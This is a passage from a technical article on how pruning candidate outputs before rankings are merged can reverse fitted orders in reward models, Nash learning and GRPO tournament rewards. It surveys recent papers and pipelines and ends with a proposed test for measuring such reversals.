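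Removing an output that every rater puts last still changes neither the order of the other outputs nor the gaps between their scores. Such an output never wins, so training keeps lowering its score. In the limit, comparisons with it add nothing to the loss and don't influence the other scores. If training stops early, removing the output may have a small effect.

The next stage of training can magnify a reversal. Developers usually train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β = 5, a lead of 0.53 multiplies the odds of x against y by 14, while a lead of −0.20 multiplies them by 0.37. Removing z from an evenly divided pool therefore changes the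 odds by a factor of nearly 40. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, uses the same kind of loss and also depends on the pool.

### When pruning cannot reverse a pair

The formula for the difference in Borda scores also shows when filtering cannot reverse the order of two outputs, a and b. Suppose raters choose a over b more than half the time, and a does at least as well as b against every other output. Then the first term is positive and none of the others is negative, so a scores above b in any pool that contains both.

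This condition holds if all choices follow a single Bradley–Terry model, because an output with a higher true score has a better chance against every opponent. With unlimited comparisons, the fit recovers the true scores, so pruning preserves both the order of the remaining outputs and the gaps between their scores. The order is also preserved without the logistic curve, as long as each output has one underlying quality and the chance of preferring one output to another rises with the difference in quality.

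A reversal can therefore occur in the ideal fit only if raters disagree or their choices depart from such a model in some other way. In Maskin's profile, x loses to y 45 to 55 but does much better than y against z.

Disagreement among raters isn't always enough for pruning to reverse a ranking. Suppose each rater's probability of preferring a to b rose linearly with the difference between that rater's utilities for them, at the same rate for every rater. The pooled choices would then depend only on average utilities, and removing candidates would never reverse the order of the rest. The logistic curve is nearly linear for small differences, so if raters disagree only mildly and choose noisily, pruning should reverse only pairs with almost equal average utility. Maskin's profile is at the other extreme, because its raters choose without any noise.

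With a limited number of comparisons, chance can also change the order. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards on which users compare the outputs of anonymous AI models. They assume that all users follow one Bradley–Terry model, so unlimited votes would produce a single correct ranking. They prove that a developer can still gain by entering the same model twice, because each copy gets its own random set of votes and the developer benefits if either copy finishes first.

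A new copy also changes the other models' scores through its comparisons with them. Hays and colleagues show that this changes any existing model's chance of winning by at most an amount proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. On Arena, the best-known of these leaderboards, s is typically in the tens to hundreds. For a prompt with three or five raters, the bound is weak, and pruning could reverse the order of two outputs simply because it discards some of the evidence about them.

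### Scores that share features

A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for all outputs and prompts. This lets it score outputs that no rater has seen, but adjusting one output's score also changes the scores of others. The Borda result assumes that each output's score can be adjusted freely and separately, so it no longer holds exactly.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that such a model can even score a dominated output above its dominator. Their construction uses three outputs, each with a near-copy, and a reward that is a weighted sum of two features. These numbers make it concrete:

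| Output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the raters value both features equally and rank the outputs a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other third want as little of feature 1 as possible, so they rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Every rater places c′ above c. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives feature 1 a weight of about 0.46 and feature 2 a weight of about 0.02, so c′ scores about −0.004, below c's score of 0.

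The same weights have to fit all the comparisons. Outputs such as a and c differ greatly in their features, so a small change in the weights greatly changes the loss on that comparison. Since c and c′ are nearly identical, ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss.

If a filter removes a, a′, b and b′, only the unanimous comparison remains, and the fit correctly puts c′ above c. Pruning has reversed the fitted order of a pair that all the raters agree on, which can't happen with free scores.

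Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward model with any of a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can rank an output above one that everyone prefers to it. Every linear rule that uses only majority preferences can do the same. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the output with the most majority victories among those that some linear reward could put there while keeping every unanimous preference. Pruning can't reverse a unanimous pair under this rule, but it can reverse other pairs, because an output's number of victories depends on which other outputs are in the list. They describe their results as theoretical and don't claim that the rule would outperform current training.

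Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure persists for two kinds of more flexible reward model. These are polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, for some limit on the size of the networks' parameters. A more flexible model could handle any particular set of outputs on which a simpler one fails, but it would fail on some other set.

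They also give an example with one rater. The reward is again a weighted sum of two features, and the weights must form a vector of length 1. Output a is at (1, 0), b is at (0, 0), and c is very close to b, with slightly less of feature 1 and slightly more of feature 2. The rater ranks them a, c, b. The two comparisons involving a pull the weights towards feature 1, so the fitted order is a, b, c. If a is missing, the only comparison left is c over b, and the fitted order matches the rater's. Removing the rater's favourite output thus reverses the fitted order of the other two, even without any disagreement between raters. The limit on the weights causes this reversal. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that disagreement among several raters can create a similar limit by itself, because it penalizes large score differences.

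They also show that, in an idealized setting, linear rewards respect every unanimous preference, even between outputs outside the training data, if the differences between compared outputs are equal in size and point evenly in all directions in the feature space. Filtering changes the mix of differences. For instance, a length limit removes comparisons between very long and short outputs, which may make the directions more or less even, depending on the data.

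In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue that richer features have a drawback of their own. They compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor, which knows exactly how often raters prefer each output to each other one, and divide the excess into two parts. One comes from features that can't distinguish outputs that raters treat differently. The other comes from pooled preferences that no single set of scores can match. In their example, raters prefer the first of three outputs to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with a probability of two thirds. Features that can't tell the first and third outputs apart force the model to predict 50 per cent for that pair. Features that separate all three outputs remove this error but expose the cycle, which no single set of scores can match.

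The best fit to that cycle gives all three outputs the same score. If a filter removes the third output, the first scores ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the second. A reward model that distinguishes more outputs can therefore pick up more of the circular preferences that make a ranking depend on which outputs are included. In experiments on three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of feature dimensions. They measured how well the scores fitted the data but did not test the effect of removing outputs.

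### Weighting near-copies

The example with 20 sampled outputs shows that the number of copies can affect a fitted order. Halpern and colleagues summarize work by Procaccia and colleagues (2025), who define a reward-learning method as robust to approximate clones if, when a near-copy is added, the copy gets almost the same score as the original and the other scores barely change. Standard Bradley–Terry training is not robust in this sense.

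To remedy this, Procaccia and colleagues weight the comparisons. They place all outputs in a space where distance measures how different two outputs are. Each output's weight is the proportion of the space closer to it than to any other output, and a comparison's weight is the product of its two outputs' weights. Ten versions of x then together have roughly the weight that one version would have had. The method also adds a small penalty for extreme scores. They prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if a small change in an output can change raters' preferences only slightly.

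The fitted order is still a Borda order, with the weights replacing the shares of the pool. The penalty doesn't affect this, because it adds a term that also rises with the score. So in Maskin's profile, x scores above y when z has more than 10 per cent of the total weight, however many copies of each answer there are.

Removing surplus copies of z barely changes that weight, so the order is stable as long as the weight isn't close to 10 per cent. But if a filter removes every version of z, its part of the space goes to x and y, and y moves ahead. The method therefore protects against the arbitrary effects of duplication but not against the removal of a distinct answer. It also depends on how the developer measures distance. Halpern and colleagues say that, instead of detecting duplicates, the developer has to specify when two responses count as close.

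### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback* treats training as a game between two policies instead of giving each output a single score. A *policy* assigns a probability to each output. In the game, each policy produces an output, and the policy whose output raters prefer wins. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average. For a fixed list of outputs, with no penalty for departing from the reference model, such a policy is a *maximal lottery*, an idea from social choice theory. A maximal lottery puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the top outputs form a majority cycle, it divides the probability among several of them.

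In Maskin's profile, y is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, with or without z. More generally, pruning a dominated output never changes the result as long as its dominator stays. Suppose d dominates z, meaning that d beats z and does at least as well as z against every output. Any output that a maximal lottery gives positive probability must tie with the lottery. If z were such an output, d would do better than z and beat the lottery, but nothing beats a maximal lottery. So z gets no probability, and removing it leaves the lottery maximal. Removing z also can't make a new lottery maximal, because z can't beat a lottery that d doesn't beat.

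Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs lack this guarantee, as the earlier 20-rater profile showed. In that profile, d dominates z, and the maximal lottery gives y a probability of 57 per cent, d 29 per cent and x 14 per cent, whether or not z is on the list. If a filter removes both d and z, x's probability rises to 100 per cent because a majority prefers it to y.

Maximal lotteries also resist duplication only partly. Exact copies have no effect, but Halpern and colleagues report that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original. Unlike the Borda count, maximal lotteries are not monotone. However, Halpern and colleagues cite a result showing that when each rater contributes one comparison and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, maximal lotteries have essentially the lowest worst-case loss of average utility of any method.

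In practice, Nash learning includes a penalty for diverging from the reference model. This weakens the protection against pruning because every output the reference model can produce, including dominated ones, keeps some probability. In Maskin's profile, training then raises the odds of x against y exactly when the trained policy gives z a probability above 10 per cent. The threshold is the same as in reward training, but the pool is now the policy's own output.

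Suppose the reference model produces x, y and z equally often, and let τ be the strength of the penalty:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty (τ = 1) | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| Weak penalty (τ = 0.1) | 41% | 55% | 4% |

With z removed, y ranks above x for every value of τ. Pruning therefore reverses their order under the strong penalty but not under the weak one.

### Population-proportional methods

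Kim, Zhang and colleagues object that reward training and Nash learning, without a reference penalty, give all the probability to one of two outputs even if only a slim majority of raters prefers it. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), they aim instead to give each output a probability in line with the share of raters who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons give only an upper limit on that share. If 30 per cent of raters prefer a to some other output, no more than 30 per cent can rank a first. The method finds the lowest such limit for each output and sets the probabilities in proportion to these limits.

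For Maskin's profile, the limits are 45 per cent for x, 55 per cent for y and 0 for z. They add up to 100 per cent, so they are also the probabilities, and removing z changes nothing. Removing any other dominated output also changes nothing, as long as its dominator stays. The dominated output's own limit is zero, because no rater prefers it to its dominator. It also never determines another output's limit, because any rater who prefers that other output to the dominator must also prefer it to the dominated one.

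Removing an undominated output can still cause a reversal. In the 20-rater profile, the method gives d 39 per cent, y 35 per cent and x 26 per cent. The limit for y is low because only 40 per cent of raters prefer it to x. If a filter removes x, y rises to 55 per cent and d to 45 per cent.

A proportional policy also wins fewer comparisons. Kim and colleagues tested the methods on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Against a film picked at random, their policy won 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for reward training and 77 per cent for Nash learning. A setting in their method that concentrates probability on outputs with higher limits can raise the win rate to 78 per cent, but the policy is then no longer proportional. Because the setting uses only the limits, pruning a dominated output has no effect at any level of the setting.

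## Filtering in actual preference-training pipelines

A filter can reverse the order of the surviving outputs only if it runs before the step that merges the raters' orders, and in many pipelines that step is easy to miss. InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it: people ranked different outputs, and the developers trained a reward model on those rankings. Such a pipeline has no collective order until training produces one, so anything that drops outputs or pairs before training comes before the merge, even if each rater has already finished ranking.

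OpenAssistant, a volunteer project with more than 13,500 contributors, built an open dataset of conversations. Several contributors ranked the replies to each prompt. Kilcher and colleagues report combining these rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, also called ranked pairs.

The project's published collection settings allowed at most two replies per message and specified three rankings, though the settings changed during collection. With two replies, no reversal is possible because removing one leaves only one. With three replies and three raters, a reversal requires a majority cycle, which occurs only when each rater's order is a different rotation of the same sequence. If the raters ordered replies at random, this would happen one time in 18. In such a cycle, removing the middle reply of the merged order would reverse the other two.

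### Outputs that disappear before ranking

OpenAssistant's volunteers labelled replies before ranking them, and the platform automatically removed messages that several users had flagged as spam. Most spam was probably removed before ranking, so the data can't show how including it would have affected the order of the other replies. Moderators could also delete individual messages at any time. Removing a deleted reply from a finished ranking leaves the others in the same order, but recomputing the ranking without that reply could reverse some of them.

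Removing empty outputs does not change the order of the rest in the all-pairs method that *RankBuffer* (2026) uses as a baseline, because empty outputs are unanimous losers. A model judge compares only the non-empty outputs, and an empty output automatically loses to every other.

Filtering out empty outputs changes the size of the rewards. With n non-empty outputs, the output ranked s gets 2(n − s)/(n − 1) − 1. The second-ranked output therefore gets 0.71 when there are eight non-empty outputs and 0.33 when there are four. The worst non-empty output gets −1, the same as an empty one, before a separate reward for correct formatting.

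Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often merge exact duplicates before training, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. Removing near-duplicates changes the comparison pool, which can reverse a fitted ranking.

Filters that drop whole prompts don't reverse the ranking of outputs within a prompt. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training on tasks with checkable answers after dropping those that the model already solved every time. This changes which tasks the model trains on, but not the order of any task's outputs.

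### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Many newer systems rank outputs during training. They often use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), which samples several outputs for a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A model judge compares the outputs, and its comparisons determine the rewards.

Dropping an output after the rewards are fixed can't reverse the ranking of the others, but it can change whether training makes one of them more or less likely. Suppose four outputs have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and training favors outputs with above-average rewards. The second output is just above the average of 0.475, so training makes it more likely. Without the last output, the average rises to 0.63, and training makes the second output less likely.

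If the filter runs before the judge, its effect depends on who meets whom:

| Each output meets | Effect of removing one output |
|---|---|
| Every other output | Every survivor loses one result |
| Its two neighbours in a ring | The two neighbours lose a result each and meet each other |
| One randomly chosen pivot | Only the pivot's own average changes, unless the pivot goes |
| The best, worst and median so far | Later outputs may get different opponents |
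| One opponent per round until it loses | The bracket changes |
| Fixed reference answers | The other results stay the same |

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses both the first and the last design. In the first, the judge compares each pair of outputs several times, the majority verdict decides the winner, and an output's reward is proportional to its number of wins. This is Copeland's rule with repeated judgments by one model in place of raters, so reversing the order of two outputs takes at least two removals.

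The judge's verdicts sometimes form cycles. Wang and colleagues appeal to Kemeny's rule to remove these cycles, but they use a shortcut that settles the most lopsided pair first and keeps later pairs consistent with it. This shortcut is essentially the ranked pairs method, so the relevant guarantees are those of ranked pairs.

Their other design compares each output only with fixed reference answers, so removing a sampled output cannot affect the rest, though changing the reference answers can. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar design that takes less compute and compares all the other outputs with one randomly chosen output, the pivot.

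*Nemotron 3 Nano* uses the ring. With 16 outputs per prompt, all pairs would require 120 comparisons, while the ring requires 16, each judged in both presentation orders. An output's base reward is its average score against its two neighbours, so it depends heavily on which outputs those are. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returned to all pairs to get better training signals. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) uses the ring with three opponents per output, so the order in which outputs finish generating affects which opponents they get.

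The Nemotron reward also includes a bonus for short answers, which can cause reversals even when the judge's scores don't change. The difference in bonus between two answers is half their difference in length, divided by the difference in length between the longest and shortest answers in the group.

In an invented example, answer a has a base reward of 4.0 and 600 words, and answer b has 3.8 and 400 words. If b is the shortest answer and the longest has 2,400 words, b's length bonus is only 0.05 larger than a's, so b stays behind. If a length limit removes that longest answer and the next longest has 800 words, b's bonus is 0.25 larger and b moves ahead. This calculation leaves out the similar bonus for short reasoning and the optional extra bonuses.

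### Choosing pairs from finished rankings

Developers often train on only some of the pairs in a ranking. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) describes three ways of turning the same human rankings into training data for a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One keeps only pairs of neighbouring outputs, one contrasts the top and bottom of each ranking, and one uses every pair. All three use the Bradley–Terry loss.

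If each rater's ranking contributes its own pairs, none of these choices prevents reversals. On the seven-rater profile with free scores, all three fits rank y, x, w when z is included and w, x, y when it isn't. With neighbouring pairs, the full-list leads are only about 0.02 each, but they have the same direction.

When developers merge the rankings first and then keep only the best and worst outputs, those two stay in the same order as in the full list. But later training combines this pair with pairs from other prompts, in a comparison pool that no longer contains middling outputs.

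Dropping low-agreement pairs can reverse the order of outputs even when every output is kept. In the seven-rater profile, raters prefer y to w and z to w by only 4 to 3. If a developer discards those two pairs as too uncertain and fits a ranking to the other four, the order changes from y, x, w, z to w, x, y, z, because the discarded pairs held all the evidence that w loses to y and z.

Ties and failed comparisons raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *RankBuffer* retries failed judge calls and computes win rates over completed comparisons, so if an output's comparison with a strong opponent never completes, its win rate is based on a weaker set of opponents. *Nemotron 3 Nano* keeps tied comparisons and breaks the ties with a second score from the judge, so every output has the same number of comparisons.

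### What the experiments varied

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, compared five tournament formats. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on travel planning with eight outputs per prompt, and measured how often judges preferred its plans to fixed baseline plans:

| Format | Comparisons | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Against one anchor output | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system, pairing outputs with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
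| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The model scored 16.4 per cent before this training. Zhang and colleagues report that random brackets eliminate good outputs too soon. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the second-best of eight outputs meets the best in the first round one time in seven. The seeded knockout first ranks outputs against an anchor, then keeps the likely best ones apart in the early rounds. The anchor format is the least exposed to pruning as long as the anchor stays, but it did worst. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how poorly it separates similar outputs.

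The win rate rose with group size, from 20.8 per cent with two outputs per prompt to 32.5 with eight and 41.8 with 16. Larger groups contain more good outputs to learn from, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having extra candidates in the ranking.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write research reports. They repeated a randomly shuffled knockout among eight outputs and gave a point for each win. These are the overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports:

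| Reward | Comparisons | After 1st epoch | After 2nd epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |

Running four knockouts takes as many comparisons as comparing all pairs. The two methods scored about the same after the first epoch, and four knockouts were 4.5 points ahead after the second. But the three-knockout setting went from best to worst between the epochs. With swings like that, a gap of a few points is weak evidence for either design. The same 72-billion-parameter model also judged the training outputs and these final reports. In *ArenaRL*, the training judge was one of the two final judges.

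None of these experiments measured how often the remaining outputs change order when others are removed, or varied the number of near-duplicates. The results suggest that the choice of opponents can affect the trained model, but they can't show that reversals caused the differences, because each training run soon produces different outputs. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that tournament rewards don't reliably track progress, because the comparison set keeps changing.

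### A test with and without the pruned outputs

A team can measure reversals directly if it has raters order some outputs that its filter would reject:

1. Choose prompts at random and have the raters order all the outputs, including those the filter will reject.
2. Merge the orders twice with the same rule. In one version, delete the rejected outputs first. In the other, merge the full orders and then strike out the rejected outputs.
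3. Count the surviving pairs that swap and the prompts whose winner changes. Count new and broken ties separately.
4. For the Borda count, mark the safe pairs, whose lead exceeds the total number of times that raters placed a rejected output between the two. If a safe pair swaps, there is a bug in the code.
5. Train reward models on both sets of comparisons, with several random seeds each. Test them all on the same new comparisons between acceptable outputs.

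A third training set with the same number of outputs removed at random would help separate the filter's effect from the loss of data. Several hundred prompts are enough to estimate roughly how often the winner changes. If it changes for 5 per cent of prompts, a sample of 400 gives a standard error of about one percentage point.

For group rewards, the team can have the judge compare every pair of outputs once, save the verdicts, and replay any tournament with and without the rejected outputs. Eight outputs require 28 comparisons per prompt, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

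Here is the test for one prompt, with invented numbers. Five raters order five outputs, and the filter rejects u for its length:

| Rater | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | q, u, p, r, s |
| 2 | q, u, p, s, r |
| 3 | p, q, r, u, s |
| 4 | p, q, s, u, r |
| 5 | p, q, r, s, u |

On the full list, the Borda scores are q 17, p 16, u 8, r 5 and s 4. Without u, they are p 13, q 12, r 3 and s 2. The six surviving pairs compare as follows:

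| Pair | Lead with u | Raters with u between | Lead without u |
|---|---|---|---|
| q over p | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| r over s | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| p over r | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| p over s | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| q over r | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| q over s | 13 | 3 | 10 |

One of the six pairs swaps, which changes the winner from q to p. Four pairs pass the safe-gap test. The pair r and s fails it, but r stays ahead of s because raters 3 and 4 both placed u between them, one with r on top and the other with s on top, so their effects on the gap cancel.

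A reward model that could score each output independently, fitted to every pair from every rater, would score q 0.29 higher than p with u included and 0.41 lower than p without it. A real reward model shares parameters across prompts, so the team needs the fifth step to find out whether that difference remains after training.
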